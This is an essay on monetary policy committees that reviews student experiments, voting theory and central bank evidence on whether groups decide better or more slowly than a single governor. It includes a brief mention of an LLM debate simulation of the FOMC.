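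Groups beat individuals by 3.7% in one experiment and 3.5% in the other, which stunned Blinder and Morgan. The similarity is less remarkable than it looks, because the percentages depend on how they chose to award points. Every round with the urn began with 40 free points, given only to prevent negative scores. Without them, groups would have averaged 46.8 points and individuals 43.7, an advantage of about 7%. The error rates don't depend on the scoring in this way. Groups made five fewer errors per hundred rounds with the urn and about six fewer per hundred games with the economy, which is better evidence that their advantage was similar in the two experiments.

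### Were the groups slower?

In the simulated economy, groups first changed the rate an average of 2.30 quarters after the shock, and individuals 2.45 quarters after it. With the urn, groups were slightly slower than individuals. Both differences are so small that they could easily be due to chance. Comparing each group with its own five members gives much the same result. In thirteen of the twenty urn sessions there was no clear difference in speed, while the group was slower than its members in four and faster in three.

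Individuals and groups had equal average lags in the simulated economy, but the individuals' lags varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.50 quarters compared with 2.75 for the groups. Students who played alone were more likely to move much too early or much too late.

These lags don't include the time groups spent talking. Blinder and Morgan didn't time anyone, but they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock in the urn game, and groups very likely took longer in the other game too, since five people had to talk. The extra time could matter a great deal in a banking panic, when a central bank may have to act within hours, but the experiments didn't include such an emergency.

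The result went against Blinder's 1996 hunch about inertia. In 2007 he concluded from the experiments that committees perform better because they make fewer mistakes, not because they wait.

The experiments may not have given inertia a fair chance to appear. The students knew that a shock was certain to arrive within ten quarters, so they had to agree only on when to change the rate and in which direction. On a real committee, a member who wants to move the rate may first have to convince colleagues that a shock has occurred, and in many months none has. The students could also act every quarter without explaining themselves to anyone, so reversing a decision lost them 10 points but caused no embarrassment. Both features would tend to make the groups quicker to act than real committees.

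### Majority rule and unanimity

Blinder and Morgan also varied how the groups decided. Under majority rule, the experimenter waited until at least three of the five students had given the same instruction. Under unanimity, he waited for all five. Every group used both rules, with half starting under majority rule and half under unanimity.

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority had little effect on speed or accuracy, even though one member could hold up the other four. With the urn, groups were a little faster under unanimity, at 6.34 draws compared with 6.85 under majority rule. In the simulated economy they were a little slower, at 2.4 quarters compared with 2.2, but that difference was not statistically significant. Groups named the right colour 89.5% of the time under unanimity and 89.2% under majority rule, and they scored 88.6 and 88.0 respectively in the simulated economy.

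Once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along immediately. Blinder and Morgan thought peer pressure or simply a wish to be cooperative might explain this. One group unanimously agreed to decide by majority vote. An observer who hadn't heard the instructions could hardly tell whether a group had been told to decide by majority or unanimously.

This makes the result much weaker as a guide for central banks. A voting rule matters when a minority still disagrees after discussion, as in February 2026, when four members of the Bank of England's committee wanted a cut and lost by one vote. The students had little reason to keep disagreeing, because they all wanted the same thing, mostly didn't know one another, and would start another round in a few minutes. So the experiments show that the rule makes little difference to people who agree easily, but they provide almost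 no evidence on how it affects people who don't.

In their second spell with the urn, groups that had begun under unanimity averaged 88.7 points, and groups that had begun under majority rule averaged 85.2. Blinder and Morgan treated this difference as a fluke, which seems right given how many comparisons they made. The students' individual scores tended in the opposite direction, and the pattern did not reappear in the simulated economy. These results give little support to the idea that having to reach full agreement taught the first set of groups to listen to each other.

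### Practice and repeated players

Practice is harder to rule out in the simulated economy than with the urn. The sessions ended with group play because there wasn't time for another individual round, so the students had more experience, on average, when they played in groups. Their individual scores did improve, by about 3% between the first individual round and the second.

The reported averages imply that students scored roughly 84 in their first spell alone, 88 in their first spell as a group, 87 in their second spell alone, and just under 89 in their second spell as a group. The second individual spell came between the two group spells, so comparing it with their average should remove most of the effect of practice. The groups' advantage is about 1.5 points on that comparison, half the headline figure.

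This correction may be too severe. Scores did not improve within either spell of individual play. They improved only after the students had played ten games in a group, which suggests that the students learned more from one another than from repetition. If so, playing in a group partly explains how well they later played alone. Blinder and Morgan could not separate the two effects because they had no students who played all thirty games alone. The true advantage is probably between 1.5 and 3 points.

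Another objection is that the 2,400 games provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they came from only 100 students in 20 sessions. A group that misunderstood the economy in one game probably misunderstood it in the next, so a test that treats the games as independent will make the result look too certain. In their 2008 paper, Blinder and Morgan re-estimated the difference with a method that allows games from the same session to resemble each other. The groups' advantage was 3.02 points, with a standard error of 0.57, so the plausible range is about 1.9 to 4.1 points. This method accounts for the repeated players but not for practice, because it still compares all the group games with all the individual ones.

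By the same method, groups were an estimated 0.15 quarters faster than individuals, with a standard error of 0.21. In simulated time, this is compatible with groups being anywhere from about seven weeks faster to about three weeks slower. The experiment therefore rules out a long delay but not a short one.

Two later experiments support the main result. Blinder and Morgan reran their game at Berkeley and again found that groups scored higher and were no slower. At the London School of Economics, *Committees versus individuals* reports average scores of 68 for committees and 41 for individuals, on a scale that penalized misses four times as heavily as Blinder and Morgan's. The students played alone again at the end of those sessions, as a check on the effect of practice, and their scores dropped. All three experiments used students and very similar model economies, however, so they confirm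 that the result is not specific to one campus but do not show that it holds in other settings.

More recently, researchers have used language models in place of human players. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) simulates the FOMC with several models that read policy texts and economic indicators, debate, and then predict the committee's decision. Across 60 real meetings between 2000 and 2025, models that didn't interact leaned heavily towards predicting no change, and debate reduced this bias. This is weak evidence against the idea that discussion makes committees slower to change rates. But the models were scored on whether they matched the FOMC's decisions, right or wrong, so the study doesn't test whether groups set better rates. Nor did the models match those decisions especially well. Their F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect,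 was 0.48.

### From students to central bankers

Blinder and Morgan defended their use of students by arguing that the experiment was about as perplexing for students as real policy is for central bankers. Central bankers face a far more complicated economy, but they know much more about it and have experience and a large staff, while the students faced a simple economy about which they knew almost nothing. This is a reasonable defence of the task, but it doesn't show that experts gain as much from a group as beginners do. Blinder and Morgan's later results suggest that they might not. When the members of a group averaged one point more alone, the group scored only about 0.4 points more together, so stronger players gained less. Some of this is bound to be luck, since students who do badly by chance in the first stage will tend to do better in the next one, with or without a group. Still,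 it would be risky to assume that a committee of experienced economists gains as much as the students did.

A more serious limitation is that the students all had the same goal. Blinder and Morgan paid them to aim at the same two targets, with equal weight on each, so they could disagree only about how the economy worked. Psychologists call this an intellective task, which means finding a right answer, as opposed to judging what is right or wrong. Blinder and Morgan regard most monetary policy as intellective, but they accept that members of real committees, including the FOMC, may also disagree about the goals themselves. No student was a hawk or a dove, owed an appointment to a politician, or had a reputation to protect. If committee members want different things, discussion may lead to a bargain rather than a better answer.

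The experiments test only some of the arguments that reformers made for committees. They support the claim that groups find the right answer more often than individuals do. They do not test legitimacy or resistance to political pressure. They provide little evidence on whether committees protect against a governor with extreme aims, although the groups' narrower spread of scores suggests that a group restrains a member who badly misreads the economy.

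In 2006 the economist Anne Sibert raised a different worry, that committee members may leave the hard work to others, since everyone benefits from good information whoever gathers it. Psychologists call this social loafing. Blinder found it hard to believe that this would happen on a monetary policy committee, where serving is usually the most important duty of a member's professional life. On the FOMC he had seen members prepare diligently for each meeting, partly to influence their colleagues and partly to sound clever. The experiments don't settle the disagreement. The students shared a common score, which should have tempted some of them to make less effort, and their groups still did better than individuals. But all the information was on the screen, so there was hardly any work to avoid.

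The experiments may understate what a committee can do in one respect. All five students saw the same figures, whereas a member of a real committee may know things about a region or an industry that the others don't. A real committee might therefore gain more from deciding together than the student groups did, if its members share what they know.

In another respect the experiments make committees look better than they should, because the students who played alone had nobody to consult, whereas real governors, like those of New Zealand and Israel, have had groups of advisers. A fair test would compare a committee of five with one person who listens to four others and then decides alone, but Blinder and Morgan never ran that treatment. Their results show that it helps to have five people work on the problem together. A governor with the same four advisers might have gained nearly as much,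 or might have overruled them when they were right.

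## Why did the groups do better?

Five people might set interest rates better than one for several reasons. Their mistakes may partly cancel out, a majority can outvote a member who has misunderstood the economy, and members can learn from one another. The group may also just follow whoever is best at the job. Which explanation is true matters for how central banks should make decisions. If mistakes cancel out, counting votes may be enough. If members learn from one another, they need to see each other's choices or hear each other's reasons. If groups only follow their best member, a country could appoint that person as governor and do without the committee.

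### Five independent votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that is still the simplest argument for majority voting. It concerns a choice between two answers that are equally likely to be right before anyone looks at the evidence. If each voter is right more often than not, votes sincerely and makes mistakes independently of the others, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Vandenbussche points out that this result is entirely statistical, so it doesn't require voters to persuade or teach each other.

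Students who played alone at Princeton were right 84.3% of the time, both about the colour of the balls and about the direction of their first rate change. Five independent voters with the same accuracy reach the right answer whenever at least three are right.

| Voters who are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.843⁵ | 42.6% |
| Exactly four | 5 × 0.843⁴ × 0.157 | 39.6% |
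| Exactly three | 10 × 0.843³ × 0.157² | 14.8% |
| At least three | | 97.0% |

The real groups of five were right 89.3% of the time with the urn and 90.5% in the simulated economy. Even three independent voters would have done better, at 93.4%. This calculation is only an illustration and does not come from Blinder and Morgan. Their students talked before deciding and could wait for more evidence, so a group's decision was never a single vote by five people acting separately.

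Under the theorem, majority voting reduces accuracy when each voter is usually wrong. If each of five independent voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. A committee therefore needs members who are usually right for majority voting to improve its decisions.

### Shared data and shared mistakes

The Princeton groups fell well short of 97% because their members did not make mistakes independently. Five students around one computer saw the same balls, so a chance run of blue balls from an urn that was 70% red could mislead all five at once.

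No group could have been right 97% of the time in the urn experiment without taking longer to decide. A group with that accuracy that guessed as quickly as the real groups did would have averaged about 91 points, above Blinder and Morgan's limit of 89.25 for perfect play. Five independent voters would each have drawn their own balls, giving them five times as much evidence.

Suppose the balls misled everybody in 10.5% of rounds, and each student made a personal mistake in 5.8% of the remaining rounds. Students would then be wrong 15.7% of the time when deciding alone and 10.7% of the time when deciding by majority vote in groups of five, exactly as in the experiment. Voting would remove nearly all the personal mistakes but none of the shared ones.

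When members choose a number, such as an interest rate, the size of their mistakes matters too. Let σ² be the variance of one member's judgement, which measures how widely it scatters around the right value. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the average of n judgements is 1/n² times the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². This simplifies to

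σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The part in brackets is the fraction of a single member's variance that remains after averaging.

| Correlation between members' errors | One member | Five members | Nine members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.5, five members cut the variance to 0.6σ², and adding four more cuts it only to about 0.56σ². The variance stays above 0.5σ² however large the committee is. Five members with a correlation of 0.3 do better than any number of members with a correlation of 0.5, so finding members who make different mistakes can help more than adding members. The correlations in the table are examples, and the experiments give no estimate of the real ones. But members of a real committee read the same official statistics and often the same staff forecast,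 so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

### The experiment at the London School of Economics

The Princeton students talked and decided together, so Blinder and Morgan couldn't tell whether the students gained from discussion, from seeing one another's choices or just from having five opinions. Clare Lombardelli, James Proudman and James Talbot of the Bank of England tried to find out with an experiment at the London School of Economics (LSE), which they ran on ten evenings in late 2001 and described in *Committees versus individuals*.

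The 170 students had all taken at least one university course in economics, and they formed 34 committees of five. They had to keep output (y) at 5 and inflation (π) at 2.5% by setting the policy rate (R) in this economy:

y(t) − 5 = 0.8 × [y(t−1) − 5] − 0.5 × [R(t) − π(t) − 3] + g + noise

π(t) = 0.7π(t−1) + 0.3π(t−2) + 0.2 × [y(t) − 5] + noise

The lasting shock, g, was +0.5 or −0.5 and arrived in one of the first five periods. A positive shock raises the real interest rate at which the economy balances from 3% to 4%, because a one-point rise in the real rate lowers output by 0.5. As at Princeton, inflation does not return to target on its own. The students knew that a lasting shock would come, but unlike the Princeton students, they did not know how likely it was to arrive in any given period.

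The students played four rounds alone, eight as a committee and four more alone, with ten periods in each round. In the committee rounds, each student voted at a separate computer because, in trials where a group shared one, the group's decisions tended to lean towards the views of whoever entered the votes. The program set the policy rate at the median of the five votes. Everyone then saw all five votes, without names, and what happened to the economy. Lombardelli and colleagues let members talk during four of the committee rounds but not the other four, and varied the order at random.

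Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. A policy rule that used full knowledge of the economy, including the shock, averaged 85, so playing as a committee closed about 60% of the gap between individual students and the rule. The best committee scored 83, nearly as much as the rule, while the best individual scored 71. Players lost 40 points for each percentage point of error, so individuals missed their two targets by a combined 1.5 percentage points per period on average, and committees by 0.8.

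Practice accounts for some of this difference. Individuals averaged 23 points in the first round, when many were still working out the game, and 53 in the last. Over the final four rounds they averaged 51, so the committees' advantage over experienced individuals was about 17 points rather than 27. Even this comparison isn't perfect, because the students may have played better alone after being on a committee. The 2002 version of *Committees versus individuals* says the researchers designed a session of individual play only, which would have settled the matter, but the students who came were unwilling to play it and preferred the committee version.

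### Outvoting weak players or learning from others?

Lombardelli and colleagues wanted to know how much of the advantage came from outvoting weak players. Some students scored far below zero when playing alone, which pulled down the individual average. A committee that adopts the median vote can ignore one or two such members. The researchers estimated this effect by comparing the average player with the median player, the third best of the five.

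In the final individual rounds, the average player scored 51 and the median player about 55, while the committees had scored 68. On these figures, outvoting weak players accounts for about 4 points of the 17-point gap between the average player and the committees, and something else accounts for the other 13. In the published split, which starts from the individual scores in round four, both parts are statistically significant. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute much of the part that outvoting doesn't explain to members pooling their judgement and learning from one another.

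But the median player's score can understate what a median vote can achieve. If five members vote on five decisions and each is wrong once, on a different decision, then every member, including the median one, is right 80% of the time, yet the majority is right every time. This happens even though no one has learned anything and there is no weak player to outvote. The 13 points therefore include the effect of mistakes cancelling out as well as anything the students learned. Separating the two would have required the median of five votes from members who never saw each other's choices, but in the committee rounds the students always saw them.

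The students did learn something about the economy. They answered the same questionnaire about it before and after the session, and 87% of them improved their answer on how long a rate change takes to work. But they became less accurate about how strongly interest rates affect output. Those who learned most scored higher in the final rounds. The students played eight of the sixteen rounds alone, so the questionnaire can't measure how much they learned from the other members.

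The best clue is that scores fell sharply when the committees broke up, although the students knew at least as much about the economy in round thirteen as in round twelve. Much of the advantage must therefore have existed only while five people were voting together. This is consistent with members' mistakes cancelling out, and also with members correcting themselves each period after seeing the four other votes.

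Committees also changed interest rates less than individuals did. Lombardelli and colleagues measured how much each player's rate varied within a round and found that 92% of individuals varied it more than the policy rule did, compared with 9% of committees. The committees that varied it least tended to gain most. They may have learned that large changes made the economy harder to control, but a median vote is also automatically steadier because it ignores the highest and lowest votes. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since a committee that has let the economy drift needs larger changes to bring it back.

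### Did the groups just follow their best member?

The 2002 version of *Committees versus individuals* reported that committees outscored their best member by 68 points to 65, but the evidence was weak, as the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The best member's score also included the first four rounds, when even good players were still learning. In the 2005 version, Lombardelli and colleagues also compared committees with the member who did best in the last four rounds. The committees did no better than this member, but they did significantly better than the second-best member.

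This stricter comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees. Whoever scores highest in four rounds has usually been lucky as well as skilful, so picking the winner afterwards overstates that person's skill. The safest conclusion is that the committees were about as good as their best member. In principle, then, a country could do as well with a single governor if it could identify the best candidate in advance.

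It is difficult to pick the best individual in advance. Vandenbussche cites a similar problem in economic forecasting, where the model with the best past record often forecasts poorly and simple combinations of several models are hard to beat. He also cites studies where groups that solved problems repeatedly did better over time than their best member, although on any single test they did not beat the individual who did best. Both findings make sense if different people or models are best on different occasions.

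Blinder and Morgan instead asked whether the members' results alone could predict how well their group would do. For each of the twenty groups in each experiment, they compared the group's speed, accuracy and score with those of its average, median and best member. If groups simply followed their best member, for instance, the groups whose best members were strongest should have done best.

Neither the average, the median nor the best member predicted the group's results well. Members' average speed explained about a third of the variation in group speed in both experiments, but in the simulated economy their average accuracy and score explained almost none of the variation in the group's. The median member was usually a better predictor and in one case explained 54% of the variation. Yet in the simulated economy, groups with a more accurate or higher-scoring median member did slightly worse.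 The best member never explained more than 28%. Blinder and Morgan concluded in their 2005 paper that these simple theories fail and that interactions within the group seem to matter.

The failure of these predictions doesn't show that the groups were more than the average of their members, because there may have been little skill to predict from. Blinder and Morgan also tested whether any of the 100 students in each experiment scored reliably above or below the others. With the urn, four did, and about five would be expected by chance. In the simulated economy, fifteen did. If players differ mostly in luck, even a group that always followed its median member would be hard to predict, because luck in one game doesn't predict luck in the next. The groups' higher scores are better evidence that they were more than the average of their members, though again the members' mistakes may have cancelled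 out.

### When does discussion help?

The LSE committees scored 67 points when they could talk and 69 when they couldn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Lombardelli and colleagues were surprised, especially as discussion had seemed to help when Bank of England staff tried the game. They reasoned that members could learn as much by watching each other's votes as by talking, as people can learn snooker or chess by watching. The quality of the discussion also varied. Some groups talked only about which rate to set, while others talked about how the economy worked.

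Everyone in the main experiment saw the same figures, so no one had private information to share. The economist Tom Sargent suggested a variation in which members did have private information. Each member received a separate signal that the lasting shock had arrived, with a random delay of up to two periods, so a member who heard early could warn the others. The 2002 version of *Committees versus individuals* reports that committees in this variation averaged 73.4 points with discussion and 65.2 without it. Only fifteen students in three committees took part, too few for a statistical test, but the result fits the idea that discussion helps mainly when members know different things.

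Discussion may also help because a vote reveals little of the reasoning behind it. *Monetary Policy Committees and the Benefits of Deliberation* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2003) models members who are unsure about both the level of inflation and how strongly interest rates affect it. A member who votes for a small rate rise may believe that inflation is far above target and that interest rates are powerful, or that inflation is only slightly too high and interest rates are weak. Both sets of beliefs lead to the same vote, so colleagues can learn which one the member holds only if the member explains.

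Gerlach-Kristen simulated a committee of ten and measured the average squared gap between the rate it set and the ideal one. This error was 36% smaller than a single policymaker's when the members voted without talking, 69% smaller when they talked but partly misunderstood each other, and 76% smaller when they shared everything they knew. These figures probably overstate the gain for a real committee, because the model assumes that members' errors are uncorrelated and that nobody exaggerates to sway the vote. Gerlach-Kristen also cites the LSE experiment as evidence that discussion improves decisions, but the experiment's main version found no such benefit.

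A governor can also learn from a discussion, so none of this shows that members need a vote. But research suggests that a governor might not make full use of advice. In experiments that Vandenbussche reviews, the psychologist Ilan Yaniv asked people to estimate the dates of historical events and then showed them other people's estimates. The advice improved their estimates, but by less than it could have, because they gave their own opinions too much weight and discounted the opinions furthest from their own. More knowledgeable people discounted advice more. A governor with four advisers might do the same, whereas in a committee of five each vote counts equally. Equal votes are not always an advantage, though, because a governor who knows much more than the advisers should give the advisers' opinions less weight.

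### What reduces the gain

Committees can fail to use what their members know. In several experiments that Vandenbussche describes, the psychologist Garold Stasser and colleagues gave some facts to every member of a group and others to only one. The groups mostly discussed the facts that everyone already had, and sometimes chose wrongly because the decisive fact never came up. This happened less when the discussion was longer and when members knew who was expert in what. A committee that includes a specialist in the labour market may therefore gain little unless the other members know to ask about it.

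Members who want different outcomes may also hide what they know. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen modelled a committee of three deciding whether to abandon the status quo. Under unanimity, a member who wants change has a reason to hide evidence for the status quo, since one doubtful colleague can block the decision. The others know this, so they have less trust in what they hear. In the model, majority rule led to more honest discussion and fewer errors. The student experiments could not detect this problem, because their players all had the same goal.

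A more basic problem is social loafing, Sibert's worry that members will leave the work of gathering information to others. The independent voters described earlier are each right 84.3% of the time. If that accuracy comes from careful preparation, and a member who stops preparing can only guess, a single governor who stops preparing falls to 50% accuracy. One such member reduces the accuracy of a committee of five from 97.0% to 93.4%, and that of a committee of nine only from 99.3% to 98.6%. One unprepared member does less harm on a larger committee, which makes it easier to leave the work to others. But if all nine members do this, the committee's accuracy falls to 50%.

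A 2004 model by the economist Nicola Persico, summarised by Vandenbussche, examines how voting rules affect this temptation. Members decide how much effort to put into gathering information, then vote on whether to abandon the status quo. If each member's information is unreliable, requiring nearly everyone to agree weakens the incentive to gather it, because near-unanimity is unlikely however any one member votes and being better informed seldom changes the result. Vandenbussche warns against applying this directly to central banks, because Persico's members don't talk before voting, and a real committee that seeks consensus can bargain over the interest rate instead of accepting or rejecting a fixed proposal.

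Blinder may be right that central bankers prepare diligently, but even a slight loss of effort could outweigh the benefit of a larger committee. When members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, moving from five members to nine reduces the variance of their average by only 7%. If members of the larger committee took less care, and the variance of each member's judgement rose by 8% as a result, a committee of nine would be no more accurate than one of five.

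## Are real committees slower or more cautious than a single governor?

Alan Blinder left the Federal Reserve believing that committees are slow to change course. *The Governance of Monetary Policy* (Gai 2023), a background paper for the inquiry into Australia's central bank, reports that the FOMC had struck him as prone to compromise and inertia. But in his later experiments, groups of students changed the interest rate as promptly as individuals did. Both observations could be right if the experiments left out whatever slows a real committee.

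### What the students did not have to overcome

The students shared one goal and one score, so they soon ran out of things to disagree about, but central bankers can disagree for years. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues, 2025) describes an FOMC whose members often disagree, sometimes sharply, before they announce a single policy. A column on the same research from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, attributes the differences in FOMC transcripts less to disputes over data than to lasting differences in what members believe about how monetary policy works. The students could learn from another quarter's figures whether a shock had arrived, but new figures are less likely to change the mind of a central banker who has long believed that interest rates work slowly.

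Members with lasting differences have to bargain, and many committees seek more agreement than the law requires. Vandenbussche notes that most central bank laws require a simple majority, but that members often reach a consensus first and then vote to confirm it. He cites Janet Yellen, who later chaired the Fed, as saying that economists' models overlook members' spirit of cooperation and their respect for the chair's authority. According to *The Role of the Chairman*, a chair who wants to protect the committee's credibility also seeks broad support, proposing only changes that can win a clear majority.

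The students could also change the rate whenever new figures arrived, while most central banks decide on dates fixed in advance. Fixed dates delay decisions, but a single governor can follow them too, as Israel's governors did when they announced a decision every month before the country had a committee.

### The current rate as the default

If a committee can't agree on a new interest rate, the old one stays. The economists Alessandro Riboni and Francisco Ruge-Murcia built a model around this default in *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee* (2009). The members in their model sometimes want different rates, and they care about future meetings as well as the present one.

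Suppose the interest rate is 3%, and a hawk and a dove must both agree to any change. A burst of inflation makes both want 4% this month. The dove expects to want 3% again next month, while the hawk will still want 4%. If they raise the rate now, 4% becomes the default, and the hawk can refuse to lower it at every later meeting. The dove may therefore block a rise that both want today. Both would be better off with a temporary rise, but the hawk cannot make a binding promise to reverse it.

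Maier objects that the model needs strong assumptions to produce inertia, such as an even-numbered committee that can't reach a majority. The governor's second vote often prevents such a deadlock. On a larger committee that truly decided by majority, neither the hawk nor the dove could block a change alone. The argument therefore depends on how many votes a change needs in practice, which may differ from the number required by law.

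### Five members and four votes

In a later model, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia represent consensus by requiring a supermajority to change the rate. Members first decide by simple majority whether to raise or lower it. They then vote on a series of very small steps in that direction and stop when a step fails to get the supermajority. Unlike the hawk and the dove, these members don't consider how today's rate will affect future bargaining.

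Suppose five members want rates of 3%, 3.25%, 3.5%, 4% and 4.25%. The table shows where the committee ends up from different starting points.

| Current rate | Outcome with three votes needed | Outcome with four votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.25% |
| 3.25% | 3.5% | 3.25% (no change) |
| 3.75% | 3.5% | 3.75% (no change) |
| 4% | 3.5% | 4% (no change) |
| 4.5% | 3.5% | 4% |

Under simple majority, the committee always moves to the median member's 3.5%, whatever the current rate. When a change needs four votes, the result depends on the current rate. The committee keeps any rate between 3.25% and 4%, the rates that the second and fourth members want, because neither side has four votes. At 3.75%, for example, three members want a cut and two want a rise. From 4.5%, the four members who want the lowest rates vote for cuts until the rate reaches 4%, when the fourth member has the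 rate he or she wants and stops voting for them.

If an odd number of members, N, are ranked by the rate they prefer, the median is member m = (N + 1)/2. If a change needs k votes more than a simple majority, no change can pass while the current rate lies between the rates that members m − k and m + k want. This range is wider when members disagree more or when a change needs more votes. If all members want the same rate, the range shrinks to that rate and the committee behaves like one person.

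Now suppose the rate is 3.5% and a shock raises every member's preferred rate by a quarter point. The range of rates that the committee would leave unchanged moves up to between 3.5% and 4.25%, so the committee keeps the rate at 3.5%. A single governor with the median member's views would raise it to 3.75%. If the shock raises preferred rates by a full point, the committee raises the rate to 4.25%, while the governor raises it to 4.5%. A committee of this kind ignores small shocks and responds to large ones with smaller changes than the governor would make.

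The committee can also be slow to reverse its own rate changes. If the full-point shock disappears, all five members want their original rates again. The governor returns to 3.5%, but the committee cuts only from 4.25% to 4%, because the fourth member won't vote to go lower. That leaves the committee's rate half a point higher than before the shock. Ignoring small shocks is useful when they are only noise, but failing to reverse a change in full is harder to defend.

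The model doesn't explain why members would insist on a fourth vote when the law requires only three. In *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020) concede that their supermajority rule was ad hoc and offer another reason for the same inertia. They assume that the chair can veto any change and that a change needs only a simple majority, which always includes the median member. No change can then pass while the current rate lies between the rates that the chair and the median member want. If the chair is the member who wants 4%, that range runs from 3.5% to 4%.

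### Which voting model fits which central bank?

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee: Consensus, Chairman Dominance, or Simple Majority?*, compared four models with the actual decisions of the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, the ECB, Sweden's Riksbank and the Federal Reserve. In one model a policy change needed a supermajority, in another the chair controlled the agenda, in a third the chair dictated the decision, and in the fourth the median member decided. The supermajority model fitted the decisions of all five banks best.

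This is surprising, because these committees have very different formal rules. The Bank of England, for example, needs only a simple majority. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia suggest that committees share unwritten rules that lead to similar decisions. If so, committees don't always follow them. In August 2024 the Bank of England cut its rate on a 5–4 vote, as The Manila Times' *Beware of the Fed's contrived consensus* (2024) describes, and the cut would have failed if it had needed six votes.

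In *Making Monetary Policy by Committee*, a discussion of a paper by Blinder, Ruge-Murcia (2010) gives detailed results for the supermajority model and a model with a single central banker. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square gap, in percentage points, between the model's interest rate and the actual one.

| Central bank | Decisions with no change: actual | Decisions with no change: committee model | Typical error: committee model | Typical error: single banker |
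|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 42% | 54% | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| England | 73% | 75% | 0.33 | 1.01 |
| ECB | 83% | 87% | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Sweden | 68% | 70% | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| United States | 51% | 61% | 0.75 | 1.54 |

The committee model has the smaller error in all five countries. On a broader measure of fit, its advantage is smallest in Canada, the only one whose law leaves the decision to the governor. This is weak evidence that the law matters, since Canada's Governing Council was already deciding by consensus. *How do central banks make decisions?* (2022) later found that a model in which the chair shares influence with the median member fits the council's decisions better than one in which the median member decides alone.

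The single-banker model is a weak benchmark, however. Its governor sets the rate to suit current inflation and output at every meeting, so the model predicts that the rate will never stay the same. Real single governors often leave it unchanged. The committee model may therefore do better partly because it is the only one of the two that allows any inertia.

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's 2020 study of the FOMC is a fairer test. It covers 1974 to 2008 and includes a model with a dictatorial chair who changes the rate only when it is more than a quarter point from the one he wants. A model in which the chair had to satisfy the median member still fitted better, for the whole period and under each of the five chairs. This is better evidence that bargaining affected the FOMC's decisions, although a dictatorial chair might have had reasons for caution that a fixed quarter-point threshold doesn't capture.

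Dissenting votes provide some evidence about timing. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2014), in *Dissent in monetary policy decisions*, report that dissents help to predict a committee's later decisions, as one would expect from the supermajority model. When the economy drifts slowly in one direction, some members want to respond before the others do, and the rate changes only once enough of them agree. But the finding doesn't show that the committee acted too late. The delay was harmful if the early dissenters were right, but the committee may have been right to wait if it eventually followed them for some other reason.

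### Reasons for caution that a governor shares

Committee voting doesn't explain all of the caution in actual policy rates. In Ruge-Murcia's results, the correlation between the policy rate at one decision and the next was 0.87 to 0.99 at the five central banks, but only 0.55 to 0.87 in the committee model. Actual rates are more persistent than the model's voting rule and movements in inflation and output can explain.

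Uncertainty about the effect of interest rates is one likely reason, and it would affect a single governor as much as a committee. The economist William Brainard analysed this problem in 1967. Suppose a governor wants to lower inflation by one point and expects each point on the policy rate to lower it by half a point. If the governor were certain of this, the right increase would be two points. But suppose the standard deviation of that estimate is a quarter of a point. If the governor raises the rate by x, the expected squared miss is

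(1 − 0.5x)² + (0.25x)²

The first term is the expected shortfall, and the second is the added risk from using a tool of uncertain strength. The total is smallest when x is 1.6, so the governor should raise the rate by only 1.6 points.

A committee could be bolder than a governor in this respect. If its members pooled what they knew and halved the uncertainty, the best increase would be about 1.9 points. But Gai cites research by Anne Sibert which suggests that when a group's members already lean towards caution, discussion can make them more cautious than they were on average beforehand.

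Concern for financial markets can also lead a central bank to change rates in small steps. A large, unexpected rise in interest rates lowers the price of bonds and may cause losses at banks that hold a lot of them. Smaller steps give banks and investors time to adjust. A governor who reverses a rate rise after a month may also look incompetent, even if both decisions were sensible given the data at the time. Any of these reasons could lead a single governor to make small, infrequent changes, so the caution of the FOMC or the Bank of England doesn't by itself show that committees are inert.

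### Israel before and after its committee

A better test compares the same central bank under a governor and under a committee. Very few studies do this. The most direct, *Collective versus Individual Decisionmaking* (Ruge-Murcia and Riboni, 2016), examines 257 interest rate decisions in Israel from 1995 to 2015. Britain and Sweden also moved to committees in the late 1990s, but Israel is better suited to research because it announced its decisions on fixed dates, so the record includes the months when nothing changed, and because Stanley Fischer was governor both before and after the switch to a committee.

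| | Governor decides (old law) | Committee period (new law) | Fischer, old law | Fischer, new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 190 | 67 | 63 | 37 |
| Rate left unchanged | 40% | 72% | 44% | 62% |
| Standard deviation of rate changes (points) | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The rate changed less often and by smaller amounts under the new law. Earlier governors had sometimes moved it by two percentage points at once, and twice in 1996 one governor reversed a change within a month. The committee doesn't seem to have simply approved the governor's choices, since at least one member dissented at 16 of its first 51 meetings and Fischer once had to use his second vote to break a tie.

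The pattern for Fischer is the most persuasive because it rules out a change of governor as the explanation. But the evidence is thinner than it looks, because only 21 of his 37 decisions under the new law were formally the committee's. The law took effect in June 2010, and the committee made its first decision in October 2011. Fischer had the final say on the 16 decisions in between, but Ruge-Murcia and Riboni count them as committee decisions because the minutes already recorded what each senior manager recommended.

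The increase in Fischer's share of unchanged rates, from 44% to 62%, is also only just statistically significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.044. A two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, would give about 0.09. Fischer's years as sole decision-maker also included the 2008 financial crisis, which gave any governor good reason to change the rate often.

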